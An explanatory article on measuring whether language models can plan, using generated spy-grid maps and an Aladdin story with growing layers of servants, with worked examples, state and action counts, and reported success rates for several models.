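# Testing whether language models can plan with story and puzzle problems that grow in size

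## Planning problems, story domains and how a plan is checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to get from a given situation to a desired one. Examples include stacking blocks with a robot and routing a delivery firm's trucks. Researchers have written search programs, called classical planners, for such problems since the early 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn to continue text and have no built-in planning procedure, so people have argued for years over whether they can plan at all.

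Early language models failed at even simple planning tasks, which suggested that such models couldn't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then tested language models and classical planners on 360 new tasks. In the latest version of the results, the best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. The debate has therefore moved from whether models can plan to how far they can, and a popular way to find out is to make one problem increasingly large. A researcher writes a template, such as a spy who must collect a gun and a key on a grid map, and a program generates versions with larger and larger maps. The number that increases, here the width of the map, is the difficulty knob. The share of problems solved, plotted against this number, is the success curve.

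### A door, a key and three actions

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. For example, a person is standing in a hall with a key on the floor and a locked door that leads to a vault, and the person wants to be in the vault.

A state is a full description of the world at one moment. Three yes/no facts are enough here: whether the person has the key, whether the door is unlocked, and whether the person is in the vault. At the start, all three are false. Facts that actions can change are called fluents. The fact that the hall adjoins the vault is not a fluent, because no action can change it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

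| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | The person is in the hall without the key | The person has the key |
| Unlock the door | The person is in the hall with the key; the door is locked | The door is unlocked |
| Walk into the vault | The person is in the hall; the door is unlocked | The person is in the vault |

Planning software usually stores actions as templates with blanks, such as "unlock *this door* with *this key*". A ground action is a template with every blank filled in, and a plan is a sequence of ground actions. With one door and one key, there are three ground actions.

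A program checks a plan by simulating it from the starting state. For each action, it tests the preconditions and then applies the effects. After the last action, it tests whether the goal has been met. "Pick up the key, unlock the door, walk into the vault" passes, but "Pick up the key, walk into the vault" fails at the second action because the door is still locked. A plan that passes every test is causally sound. The checker doesn't need a reference answer, so any valid plan counts as correct. Checking takes a single pass through the plan, even when finding the plan was very hard.

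Corrêa and colleagues check plans with VAL, a standard validator. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025), who built the growing spy problem, use a logic solver instead. They translate the rules of the world, the starting state, the goal and the language model's plan into one logic program, and the plan is sound exactly when that program has a solution.

Causal links also matter for stories. A causal link runs from one action to a later one when the first makes true a fact that the second requires. For example, picking up a key makes it true that the person has the key, and they need the key to unlock the door. Ware and Young (2014), in *Glaive*, add the condition that no action in between may undo the fact. If the person drops the key down a drain before reaching the door, the link is broken and the unlocking fails. Chains of causal links also show what an action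 was for. The person picked up the key to unlock the door, and unlocked the door to get into the vault.

### What a story adds

The vault problem would be the same whoever the person was. A story domain, by contrast, has several characters, each with their own goals, and an author outside the story who wants a certain ending. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014), first published in a journal in 2010, uses a small example to show why this calls for more than an ordinary planner. A king, a knight and a princess live in a castle with a tower, and the author wants the story to end with the king dead and the princess locked in the tower. A planner can return a two-step plan in which the princess kills the king and locks herself in the tower.

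The plan is causally sound but makes no sense as a story, because the reader doesn't know why the princess takes either action. A version that readers can follow takes five steps. The princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes to her, she refuses, he locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. None of the characters is working towards the author's ending, and the king would rather avoid it.

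Riedl and Young separated the author's goal from the characters' goals. Their planner accepts only intentional plans, in which every deliberate action serves a goal that the character taking it already has a reason to hold. The planner was too slow for games, where a story has to adapt while someone is playing.

Ware and Young wrote Glaive to solve the same problem faster. It starts from the opening situation, adds one action at a time, and keeps a list of actions whose motives it has not yet found. It returns a story only when the author's ending holds and the list is empty. Their example is a simplified *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Indiana Jones digs up the Ark to give it to the US Army, but the Nazis take it at gunpoint, open it and die, and the army takes it from the bodies. Although Indiana never hands it over, Glaive counts the digging as motivated because its search has also reached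 a branch in which he does. This allows characters to have plans that fail, which can create dramatic conflict.

Glaive solved a version of the Aladdin story in 0.06 seconds, while the general-purpose method it extends had found no solution after nearly five minutes. Glaive failed on two of the eight test stories.

*The Sabre Narrative Planner*, a University of Kentucky page by Sabre's makers, presents the planner as Glaive's successor. Its main addition is that characters can hold beliefs, including wrong ones. In the running example from Ware and Siler's *Sabre* (2021), a man called Tom has one coin and needs medicine for his grandmother, and a merchant at the market sells it. Sabre lets Tom walk to the market because he believes he will end up with the medicine, and because he can expect the merchant, who likes coins, to agree to the sale. The story's author scores an ending in which Tom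 brings the medicine home at 2, one in which he dies at 1, and anything else at 0. Planning in this detail is slow. The full version of the story, taken from a game, has four characters and 836 ground actions, and Sabre took 6.2 hours on average to find a first solution.

This research has produced a set of small stories with exact rules, which are useful for testing language models. Wang and Kreminski took three of them, a spy story, Aladdin and a Western, and added one or two settings to each to adjust its difficulty.

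### Why a program writes the problems

Any published problem and its solution may be in a language model's training data. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 102 block-stacking tasks from past planning competitions. On most groups of tasks that every system solved, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 found shorter plans than a classical planner that had three minutes to improve its plans. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling training data. A good general method for stacking blocks could also explain the result, and tests on old published tasks cannot show which explanation is right.

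Generated problems avoid most of this. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, using the competition's own settings. Their block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks, while an older test set that many studies had used has at most five. But even when they replaced every meaningful name with a random string (obfuscation), Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. So new tasks rule out memorised answers, but a model could still use a method it has memorised for the domain.

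A generator also lets researchers change one feature of a problem and keep the rest fixed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in block-stacking problems step by step, leaving the possible moves and the shortest plans unchanged. The language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced. The problems stayed the same size, so the change in wording alone must account for the drop.

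Some randomly generated problems will be impossible, for example because obstacles wall in the key, and failing them doesn't show that a model plans badly. Wang and Kreminski check whether each generated problem is solvable and discard those that aren't.

### Four meanings of "size"

Saying that a model copes with problems up to a certain size requires a measure of size. At least four are possible: the number of ground actions, the number of possible states, the length of the shortest plan, and the length of the prompt. These can vary separately, as two versions of the vault problem show. One version has ten keys on the hall floor, only one of which fits the door, and the other has a single key that opens ten locked doors in a row.

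| | One key, one door | Ten keys, one door | One key, ten doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground actions | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Conceivable states | 8 | 4,096 | 2,097,152 |
| Shortest plan | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Keys and doors the prompt must list | 2 | 11 | 11 |

The two larger problems have the same number of ground actions and roughly the same prompt length, but the shortest plan for one is seven times as long as for the other. The count of ground actions includes trying keys that do not fit. Wang and Kreminski likewise count actions that can never happen.

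The number of states grows fastest because each added yes/no fact doubles it. Three facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and adding a hall lamp that can be on or off makes 16. LaValle's planning textbook gives the general formula in the section *Converting to the State-Space Representation*. With *P* kinds of fact, *I* objects and *k* blanks in each fact, there are up to 2 to the power of *P* × *I*<sup>*k*</sup> states. With ten objects and two kinds of fact about pairs of objects, the limit is 2<sup>200</sup>, a number with 61 digits. Most of these states can never occur. In the vault problem, the person can reach only four of the eight, since they can't unlock the door without having held the key.

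The measures also rank real test problems differently. Wang and Kreminski's original Western has more ground actions than their spy story (68 against 44) but a shorter shortest plan (6 steps against 7). The number of ground actions in a story also depends on who wrote its rules. Aladdin has 213 in Glaive's version, 282 in the version prepared for Sabre in *Causal Necessity as a Narrative Planning Step Cost Function* (Ware, Senanayake and Farrell, 2023), and 415 in Wang and Kreminski's. Its shortest plan is nearly the same length in Glaive's version (11 steps) and Wang and Kreminski's (12).

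Debnath and colleagues ranked problems in three domains by number of objects and by length of shortest plan. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could include only problems that a small exhaustive search had solved, so little can be concluded from the figures about very long plans. Göbel and colleagues also saw a problem with counting blocks, because a task with many blocks and a trivial goal may take only a few moves. They mainly measured difficulty by the length of a classical planner's solution instead.

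### How a language model takes the test

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about a word or less, and providers charge by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, this working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and customers pay the same rate for it as for the answer. The working also counts toward the model's token limit, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer, and a careless scorer would record that as a wrong plan.

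In single-prompt mode, which Wang and Kreminski call one-off prompting, the prompt gives the model the characters, places and objects, the starting state, the goal, and every action with its preconditions and effects. The model writes the whole plan in one answer, and the checker runs afterwards. The model therefore has to keep track of the world by itself. If step 12 uses a key that is already gone, the model gets no correction before it writes the remaining steps.

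In step-by-step mode with feedback, called external calibration, the model gives one action, a simulator carries it out, and the model sees the new state before choosing again. If the action is impossible, the simulator returns the reason, for example "Destination isn't connected to starting location". The simulator keeps track of the state, so the model mainly has to choose the next move. This mode uses more tokens because the model reads and writes again at every step.

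Göbel and colleagues compared single-prompt planning with planning through a simulator on their 102 block-stacking tasks, with a limit of three minutes per task. In single-prompt mode, the model could start again whenever the checker rejected a plan, but it wasn't told what was wrong. It solved 65 tasks in this mode and 68 with the simulator, which used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task. They ran each task only once per mode, so the difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. In six cases, the model using the simulator declared the task unsolvable and stopped early, but single-prompt mode found a valid plan for four of those tasks. Göbel and colleagues think the feedback helped so little because it showed the model the current state of the blocks but left it to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal.

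## The secret agent on a growing grid

The spy story comes from the doctoral dissertation that Riedl finished in 2004 under Young's supervision. A terrorist mastermind is in the office of a fortress, and a secret agent at headquarters wants the mastermind dead. Guards at the entrance admit only people who have the right papers and no weapon.

The story has six places. Headquarters, a drop-box and a courtyard are outside the fortress, and a lobby, a cache and the office are inside. The papers are at the drop-box. The only way in is from the courtyard, past the guards, to the lobby.

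Riedl designed the story so that an ordinary planner would fail on it. In one version, the only gun is at headquarters. No plan exists, because the agent can't carry the gun past the guards and there is no weapon inside. The human author then has to work out what went wrong. In the other version, the author leaves the gun's location open, and Riedl's planner chooses it once the plan needs a gun. With the gun in the cache, the plan has eight actions. The agent goes to the drop-box, picks up the papers, walks to the courtyard, passes the guards into the lobby, goes to the cache, picks up the gun, goes to the office and shoots the mastermind.

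If the gun is in the lobby or the office, the agent skips the detour to the cache and the plan has seven actions. The shortest plan in the version that Wang and Kreminski wrote for language models also has seven actions. That version has the same number of places, and it has two characters and two objects.

The ban on weapons makes the order of events matter. An agent who picks up a gun before setting off can't get in. Riedl also listed each connection between places in one direction only, so under the rules as written, an agent who walks straight from headquarters to the courtyard can't go back for the papers.

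Wang and Kreminski's larger maps allow the agent more mistakes. The agent needs a key to get past the guards, and the guards must let an armed agent through, because Wang and Kreminski describe a plan to collect the gun and the key before passing the guards as correct in outline. The agent can also turn back. It only has to fetch the gun and the key in either order, pass the guards, and kill the mastermind.

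### From a random map to a verdict

The width of the square map, *n*, sets the difficulty. For each *n*, a generator places obstacles, the gun and the key at random. It writes each map as a logic program for the checker and as a plain-language description for the language model. A verifier then discards the maps that have no solution. Wang and Kreminski kept 50 solvable maps for each size up to 16 by 16, choosing 50 as a compromise with their computing budget.

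A map with many obstacles is more likely to have something walled in, so throwing out impossible maps leaves maps that are, on average, somewhat emptier than the ones the generator produces. The language models therefore face slightly easier maps than the generator's settings suggest. How much easier depends on how many maps the verifier rejects at each size, which Wang and Kreminski don't report.

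The description has to tell the model which places connect, and this part grows quickly, from 24 pairs of neighbouring cells on an empty 4 by 4 map to 480 on an empty 16 by 16 map. Describing the connections in words probably helps the models. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested four language models on mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, with 50 mazes at each size. When the prompt asked for reasoning, three of the four did much better with a list of connections than with a maze drawn in text characters. Success still fell in every format as the mazes grew.

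Once the model has written its plan, the checker tests it. Wang and Kreminski wrote the checker in answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a general-purpose solver, in this case clingo, looks for a set of facts that obeys all of them. The rules for the spy story divide time into numbered moments. If the agent moves to a cell at moment 0, the agent is in that cell at moment 1. The agent can move only between connected cells. A fact stays the same unless an action changes it, so the gun stays on the floor until somebody picks it up.

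The program takes the language model's plan as additional constraints that specify which action happens at each moment, starting from moment 0. If even one action in the plan is impossible, no history of the world satisfies all the constraints.

A short simulator could do the same job for the spy story alone. Wang and Kreminski chose a logic solver because it can also track motives and conflicts, which they need for the Aladdin and Western stories. The solver, clingo, could write the plans itself if a programmer deleted the lines that fix the agent's actions. It would then search for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal within a given number of moments. Wang and Kreminski use it only for simulating and checking.

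In step-by-step mode, the same solver is the simulator. Wang and Kreminski had video games in mind for this mode, where a game engine could correct a language model as the story unfolds.

### A four-by-four map by hand

Here is a small map of the same kind. Cell 3,4 means row 3, column 4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | agent | open | wall | key |
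| **Row 2** | open | wall | open | open |
| **Row 3** | gun | open | open | wall |
| **Row 4** | open | wall | open | mastermind |

The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Guards stand between 4,3 and 4,4 and let the agent through only if it has the key. Since 3,4 is a wall, the agent has no other way to reach the mastermind.

The shortest plan has 15 actions:

1. Move to 2,1 and then to 3,1. Pick up the gun. (3 actions)
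2. Move to 3,2, then 3,3, 2,3, 2,4 and 1,4. Pick up the key. (6 actions)
3. Move back to 2,4, then 2,3, 3,3 and 4,3. (4 actions)
4. Pass the guards to 4,4 and kill the mastermind. (2 actions)

Now suppose a language model writes the same plan but leaves out cell 2,3 on the way to the key. Its sixth action takes the agent from 3,3 straight to 2,4. These two cells touch only at a corner, so the move is impossible and the whole plan fails. The plan gets the same score as a blank answer, even though the other 13 actions make sense and the plan correctly reflects that the agent needs the gun and the key and must pass the guards.

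In step-by-step mode, the same mistake would waste one turn. The simulator would reject the move and return a message that the cells don't connect. The agent would still be at 3,3, and the model could continue through 2,3.

### How big is a 16 by 16 map?

According to Wang and Kreminski, an *n* by *n* map has 6*n*² + 8 ground actions and 2*n*² + 7 fluents. A 16 by 16 map therefore has 1,544 ground actions and 519 fluents.

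The formula for fluents is easy to rebuild. Each of the two characters may or may not be in each cell, which gives 2*n*² facts. Each character is alive or dead (2 facts), each may or may not have each of the two objects (4 facts), and the gun is loaded or not (1 fact). The formula for ground actions is harder to rebuild, because the four types of action that Wang and Kreminski list (moving, moving through guards, killing and picking up) come to only 4*n*² + 8 for two characters. Their formula does match their count for the original story, where six places give 6 × 6 + 8 = 44. Under either formula, the number of actions grows with the number of cells.

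The 519 yes/no facts can be combined in 2<sup>519</sup> ways, a number with 157 digits. Nearly all of these combinations are impossible, with the agent in many cells at once or in none.

In Riedl's original rules, only the agent can move, and the mastermind waits in the office. If the same holds on the grid, a state consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent has the gun, whether the agent has the key, and whether the mastermind is alive. With 256 cells, that makes at most 256 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 states. In half of them the mastermind is dead and the story is over, so a planner has to consider at most 1,024 states plus the ending.

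The small map above has exactly 47 reachable states. The agent can be in any of 11 cells outside the mastermind's, with or without the gun and with or without the key, which makes 44 states. Inside the mastermind's cell, the agent must have the key and may or may not have the gun, which adds two. In the last state, the mastermind is dead. The fluents of a 4 by 4 map, by contrast, allow about 550 billion combinations.

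A program can search 47 or 1,024 states by brute force. The standard method is breadth-first search, which lists every state the agent can reach in one action, then in two, then in three, and skips any it has already listed. On the small map, one action takes the agent to 1,2 or 2,1. The only new state after two actions has the agent at 3,1. After three actions there are three new states, in which the agent has picked up the gun, moved to 3,2, or moved to 4,1. The search stops when the mastermind is dead, and the plan it has found is guaranteed to be a shortest one. The small map takes a few minutes with a pencil, and a laptop finishes a 16 by 16 map almost instantly.

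Even if the mastermind could also walk around and pick things up, the problem would have at most about 2.4 million states, which is still a small number to search. So these problems are hard only for a solver that doesn't search systematically or that loses track of its search.

### What a larger map adds

A bigger map mainly makes the walk longer. If the agent, the gun, the key and the mastermind all fell at random on an empty map, two of them would be about 2*n*/3 steps apart on average. The agent makes three such trips and also has to pick up two things and kill the mastermind. This gives a rough idea of how long the plans are:

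| Map | Ground actions | States before the killing, at most | Typical plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 104 | 64 | about 11 |
| 8 by 8 | 392 | 256 | about 19 |
| 12 by 12 | 872 | 576 | about 27 |
| 16 by 16 | 1,544 | 1,024 | about 35 |

Obstacles and a detour to the guards would lengthen the plans, and choosing well which object to fetch first would shorten them slightly. Still, from the smallest map in the table to the largest, the number of ground actions rises about fifteenfold, while the plan becomes only about three times as long. Plotting results against ground actions would therefore suggest a much steeper increase in difficulty than plotting them against plan length.

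To kill the mastermind, the agent needs the gun and must get past the guards, which requires the key. These are the only causal links between parts of the plan, and they are the same on every map. There are also always two sensible outlines, getting the gun first or the key first. A person could trace the shortest route for each outline and pick the shorter one, whether the map is 4 by 4 or 16 by 16.

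A larger grid lengthens the chain of causal links, because each move puts the agent in the cell where the next move starts. But these links are all alike, and checking one only means checking that two cells connect. A problem could grow deeper in other ways if, for example, the key were in a locked room, whose own key was in another locked room, and so on. The planner would then have to reason backwards through more and more steps to work out what to fetch first. Wang and Kreminski's grid never requires this, however large it gets.

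Some language models fail at navigation alone. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) tested three chat models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, on mazes with nothing to collect and nobody to kill. All three had a success rate of about zero by 10 by 10. In a smaller test, the success rate of the reasoning model o3-mini collapsed by 15 by 15. As the mazes grew, success rates fell at nearly the same rate on easy, medium and hard layouts, so size mattered much more than the difficulty of the layout.

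So trouble following a long route could explain the whole drop in success as the spy maps grow. A test would be to give the models the same maps without the gun, the key and the guards, and ask only for a route to the mastermind. If success fell just as quickly, those extra elements would not be contributing to the drop. Wang and Kreminski's results don't include this comparison.

### Thirty attempts at the original story

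Before turning to the grids, Wang and Kreminski gave the six-place story to six models. They tested OpenAI's chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, its early reasoning models o1-mini and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They count Claude 3.7 as a reasoning model. Each model made 30 attempts in each mode.

| Model | Sound plans, single prompt | Sound plans, step by step with feedback |
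|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 13 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| o1-mini | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| o1 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.7 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All 30 attempts were at the same problem, so GPT-4o's score of 13 measures how reliably it solves this one story. It might do better or worse on another story of the same size. Thirty attempts are also too few to distinguish a score of 26 from one of 28.

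GPT-4o improved most with feedback, from 13 to 29, which fits a model whose plans are roughly right but contain small mistakes. The two columns measure different abilities, because a model must write a flawless plan to succeed with a single prompt, while with feedback it only has to succeed eventually.

GPT-3.5 never succeeded, even though the simulator explained each impossible action. This kind of feedback can show a model that a move is illegal but not which move to make instead, so it helps little if the model can't work that out itself.

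Most of the other scores are at or near 30. Four models get full marks and a fifth misses one, so this test can't show which of them plans best, but the grids are hard enough for these models to fail.

### Fifty maps at each size

Wang and Kreminski plot success against map size for several set-ups and describe the main results in words:

- With a single prompt, o1 did best at every size up to 16 by 16.
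- The success of o1-mini with feedback fell off slowly as the maps grew, and overall it matched o1.
- Even without feedback, o1-mini did much better than GPT-4o with feedback.

On the original story, GPT-4o with feedback solved 29 of 30 and o1-mini without feedback solved 28 of 30, which is effectively a tie. On the larger maps, o1-mini was clearly ahead. Such a large difference, absent on the small story, is a good argument for tests with adjustable difficulty. It probably didn't appear there because in a world with six places the agent is never more than a few moves from anything useful. On a large map, the agent may need to walk ten or more cells towards the key before anything happens, and a model that picks one step at a time has many chances to switch to a different route.

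The success rate of o1 was similar to that of o1-mini with feedback, but o1 had the harder job because it had no simulator to keep track of the agent's position. The similar rates therefore don't show that the two models plan equally well.

On small maps the models often found the shortest route, although nobody had asked them to, but this is fairly easy. On an empty grid, every route that never moves away from its destination is a shortest route, and there are usually many of them, so the model mostly has to avoid wandering. It also has to choose whether to fetch the gun or the key first, and guessing gets that right half the time. Obstacles make the task harder, but a small map has little room for long detours. The checker accepts any valid plan, so longer routes get the same score and the success curves don't measure route quality.

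Wang and Kreminski conclude that language models after GPT-4 can generally write causally sound stories up to a certain scale. The evidence supports this for o1 and o1-mini, at least for stories with one active character and one errand. But a model that can handle 1,544 ground actions on a grid may not handle as many in other kinds of problems. Most of the actions on the grid are moves to some cell, and the agent can reach at most four cells at any moment, so a model can easily rule out nearly all of them.

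### How the plans go wrong

As the maps grow, the models' plans begin to skip steps. According to Wang and Kreminski, the failed plans often still have the right outline, with the agent finding the gun and the key before passing the guard to kill the mastermind. They fail like the example worked out above, where an otherwise sensible plan contains a jump between two cells that don't connect.

There are at least two possible explanations. A model may lose track of where the agent is and wrongly treat two cells as connected. Or it may have the right route but leave out steps when writing it down, as people do. A novelist might write that a spy crossed the courtyard to fetch a key without describing each step, and language models learn from a lot of text like this. Wang and Kreminski observe that o1 rarely invented paths that didn't exist on the spy maps, which fits the second explanation slightly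 better. But the checker can't distinguish a skipped cell from an invented connection, so this is only weak evidence.

*Lost in Aggregation* tested models on decisions at maze junctions, both on their own and as part of a full route. The models made the same decision less reliably as part of a route, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. So a longer route gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and it also seems to make each mistake more likely. A model that only abbreviated its routes wouldn't necessarily show this pattern. If the spy maps work the same way, losing track must account for at least part of the problem.

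Whether skipped cells matter depends on the use. Many video games already have software that finds a route between two points, so a game could accept "go to the key" and fill in the cells itself. A plan with the right outline would then be good enough. For a robot without such software, the skipped cells would be a failure. A second score for the outline alone would separate these cases. Because the outline is the same on every map, success on that score would probably fall much more slowly as the grid grows.

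GPT-4o had a different problem when it worked step by step. Sometimes the agent set off for the gun, turned back to get the key, and then turned again for the gun, without ever finishing the task. The simulator can't help with this because every move is legal.

The errand makes this kind of dithering easy because the agent needs both objects and can fetch them in either order, so at every step it has two reasonable places to go. If the model decides afresh each time, the state of the world doesn't show which one it chose before. A person would settle on the gun and keep going. The original fortress would have caused less of this trouble, because there the agent can't get to the gun until after using the papers. A similar lack of direction may be why feedback helped so little in Göbel and colleagues' block-stacking tests.

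Researchers could test this explanation by having the simulator add a line to each prompt with the model's last stated aim, such as "you are on your way to the gun". If GPT-4o then stopped turning back, that would suggest it understands the map but forgets what it intended to do. Wang and Kreminski did not have time to try more elaborate prompts.

### What the spy story leaves out

In some ways this is hardly a story, because the agent acts while the mastermind only waits. In Riedl's version the agent wants the mastermind dead from the start, which gives every useful action a motive, so a planner that ignored motives would produce the same plans. Wang and Kreminski therefore use the spy story to test only causal soundness, and treat it as a link to earlier work on language models and classical planning.

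The maps also don't test whether a model can recognise an impossible problem. Riedl's original point was that a planner should notice when the gun is in the wrong place and do something about it, but the verifier removes every unsolvable map before a language model sees it. The test could easily keep some of these maps and ask models to identify them, since the breadth-first search above also proves that no plan exists when it runs out of new states without finding one.

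The results are also old. Wang and Kreminski published them in June 2025 and tested models from 2023 to early 2025. The problems, logic programs and prompts are public, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with current models. Newer models still have trouble with some puzzles on grids. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 had to push boxes around a board described in text. With a single prompt, it solved 77.3% of the levels with one box but only 53.3% of those with three. These puzzles are less forgiving than the spy's, however, because a box can get stuck in a corner for good, while a spy on a grid could walk back from a mistake.

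## Aladdin: orders passed through layers of servants

The Aladdin story has five characters, most of whom act for their own reasons, while the spy story has a single character who does everything and always has the same motive.

Riedl and Young wrote the story to test their planner. King Jafar lives in a castle with Jasmine and with Aladdin, a knight who is loyal to him. On a mountain, a dragon has a magic lamp with a genie inside. The author wants the king to marry Jasmine and the genie to die, but at the start none of the characters wants either thing. The planner's story has 13 actions:

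| Step | Action | Reason for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The king sees Jasmine and falls in love | None needed; this is an accident |
| 2 | The king orders Aladdin to get him the lamp | He wants to marry Jasmine |
| 3–7 | Aladdin goes to the mountain, kills the dragon, takes the lamp, returns and gives the king the lamp | The king's order |
| 8–9 | The king summons the genie and commands it to make Jasmine love him | He wants to marry Jasmine |
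| 10 | The genie casts a love spell on Jasmine | The king's command |
| 11 | The genie's appearance frightens Aladdin | None needed; this is an accident |
| 12 | Aladdin kills the genie | The fright |
| 13 | The king and Jasmine marry | His love and her enchantment |

The shortest plan in Wang and Kreminski's version has 12 steps. Their version allows only two kinds of goal: a certain character is dead, or a certain character has the lamp. So the king can only order a killing or send for the lamp, whereas in the original he could order anything.

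### When does an action have a reason?

Riedl and Young also gave the story to an ordinary planner that ignored motives. Its plan left out the king's order, his command to the genie and the genie's frightening appearance, but kept the other ten actions. Aladdin still fetches the lamp and kills the genie, but the reader never learns why.

To exclude such plans, Riedl and Young defined the commitment frame, a group of actions that a character takes in pursuit of one goal. Patrik Haslum (2014), in *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*, condensed their definition into four conditions:

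- The same character performs every action in the group.
- The last action makes the goal true.
- An event before the group gave the character this goal.
- Every other action leads to the last one, either through causal links or by giving another character a reason to help.

A plan is intentional if every action in it, except accidents, belongs to at least one commitment frame. Wang and Kreminski based their check for motives on Haslum's method of translating problems that require intentional plans into ordinary planning problems.

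Killing the dragon in step 4 qualifies. It belongs to the group of steps 3 to 7, which Aladdin performs so that the king will have the lamp. The king's order gave Aladdin this goal beforehand, and handing over the lamp achieves it. Killing the dragon contributes to this goal because it lets Aladdin take the lamp from the dragon's body.

In a version where the king gives no order, Aladdin wanders to the mountain, the dragon frightens him, and he kills it and takes the lamp. The killing is still motivated, because the fright made him want the dragon dead. The journey isn't, because it happened before the fright. Taking the lamp isn't either, because no event has given him a goal that the lamp would serve. A motive counts only if the starting situation or an event in the plan establishes it, so it isn't enough that anybody would want a magic lamp.

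Motives make the search harder for planners too. Riedl and Young's planner works backwards, so it first has to settle on how the king and Jasmine come to be married. In their rules a wedding has six effects, and each partner may be marrying for any one of them or for none, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. With two possible places for the wedding, the planner starts with 98 options. It took about 12.3 hours to find the story, though most of that time went to clearing memory. Without hints about which goals suited which characters, it ran out of memory.

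### A steward between the king and Aladdin

To make the story larger, Wang and Kreminski put layers of servants between the king and Aladdin. One setting controls the number of layers and another controls the number of servants in each. A generator then adds random "loyal to" links from lower layers to higher ones, making sure that at least one chain of loyalty runs from Aladdin up to the king. Only Aladdin can leave the castle, so the king's wish has to reach him through such a chain.

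In the smallest case, the only servant is a steward, who is loyal to the king and has Aladdin's loyalty. A strict reading of Haslum's conditions rules out the obvious plan, in which the king asks the steward for the lamp, the steward passes the request to Aladdin, and Aladdin brings the king the lamp. The steward's goal is for the king to have the lamp, and the steward's own last action must achieve that goal. But Aladdin hands over the lamp, so the steward's order belongs to no commitment frame.

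A plan that meets the conditions sends the lamp back the way the order came:

1. The king orders the steward to get him the lamp.
2. The steward orders Aladdin to bring the steward the lamp.
3. Aladdin goes to the mountain, kills the dragon, takes the lamp and returns. (4 actions)
4. Aladdin gives the lamp to the steward.
5. The steward gives the lamp to the king.

The steward's frame now contains the order in step 2 and the handover in step 5. The order leads to the handover because it gives Aladdin a reason to fetch the lamp. On this reading, each servant adds two actions, an order and a handover, so one steward lengthens the shortest plan from 12 actions to 14.

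One language model writes the whole story and decides what the steward and every other character do. The test therefore does not measure how well AI agents delegate work to one another, since separate agents could misunderstand or ignore an instruction.

### From 415 ground actions to 666

The size of the problem depends on the number of characters, *N*, which is five plus the number of servants. Wang and Kreminski give the number of ground actions as 2*N*³ + 6*N*² + 3*N*. The formula follows from their list of action types if each order names the character who receives it:

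| Type of action | Number | *N* = 5 | *N* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to one of two places | 2*N* | 10 | 12 |
| Appear threatening | *N* | 5 | 6 |
| Kill, marry, give the lamp, take the lamp from a body, fall in love | 5*N*² | 125 | 180 |
| Order someone to get the lamp | *N*² | 25 | 36 |
| Order someone to kill someone | *N*³ | 125 | 216 |
| Make one character love another by a spell | *N*³ | 125 | 216 |
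| **Total** | 2*N*³ + 6*N*² + 3*N* | **415** | **666** |

The number of ground actions grows quickly because two types of action involve three characters each. The count includes absurd actions, such as Jasmine ordering the dragon to kill itself. With two layers of two servants, the problem has nine characters and 1,971 ground actions, more than the 1,544 on the largest spy map.

Wang and Kreminski left motives out of the count because they don't grade the models on the reasons behind each action. But a model still has to make sure suitable reasons exist for its plan to be valid. Five characters allow ten possible goals, since any of them could be dead or have the lamp. If the count listed each deliberate action once for every goal it might serve, it would include ten times as many deliberate actions.

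### Half marks for two models, zero for four

Wang and Kreminski tested the same six models on the original story, giving each 30 attempts in single-prompt mode only. OpenAI's o1 wrote a valid plan in 14 attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in 15. The other four models produced none, although o1-mini and Claude 3.5 had solved the spy story in most of their attempts.

A model that scores 14 out of 30 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%, so the test can't show which of the top two models is better. Their lead over the other four is far too large to be due to chance.

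Only o1 was tested on the larger networks, with 50 random sets of loyalties for each setting. Its success rate fell as the networks grew, and even a single servant between the king and Aladdin cut it sharply.

The extra length alone probably doesn't explain this drop. If o1's mistakes were independent, a 47% success rate on 12-action plans would mean it got each action right about 94% of the time. At that rate, two more actions would lower its success only to about 41%. So the servant seems to add a difficulty of its own. One possible cause is the lamp's return journey. A model that lets Aladdin hand the lamp straight to the king, as most storytellers would, might fail every time.

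The models also generally did better on chains, which have one servant per layer, than on other networks with the same number of servants, even though chains need longer plans. Four servants in a chain would need a plan of about 20 actions, while two layers of two would need only about 16. Both networks have nine characters and therefore the same number of ground actions.

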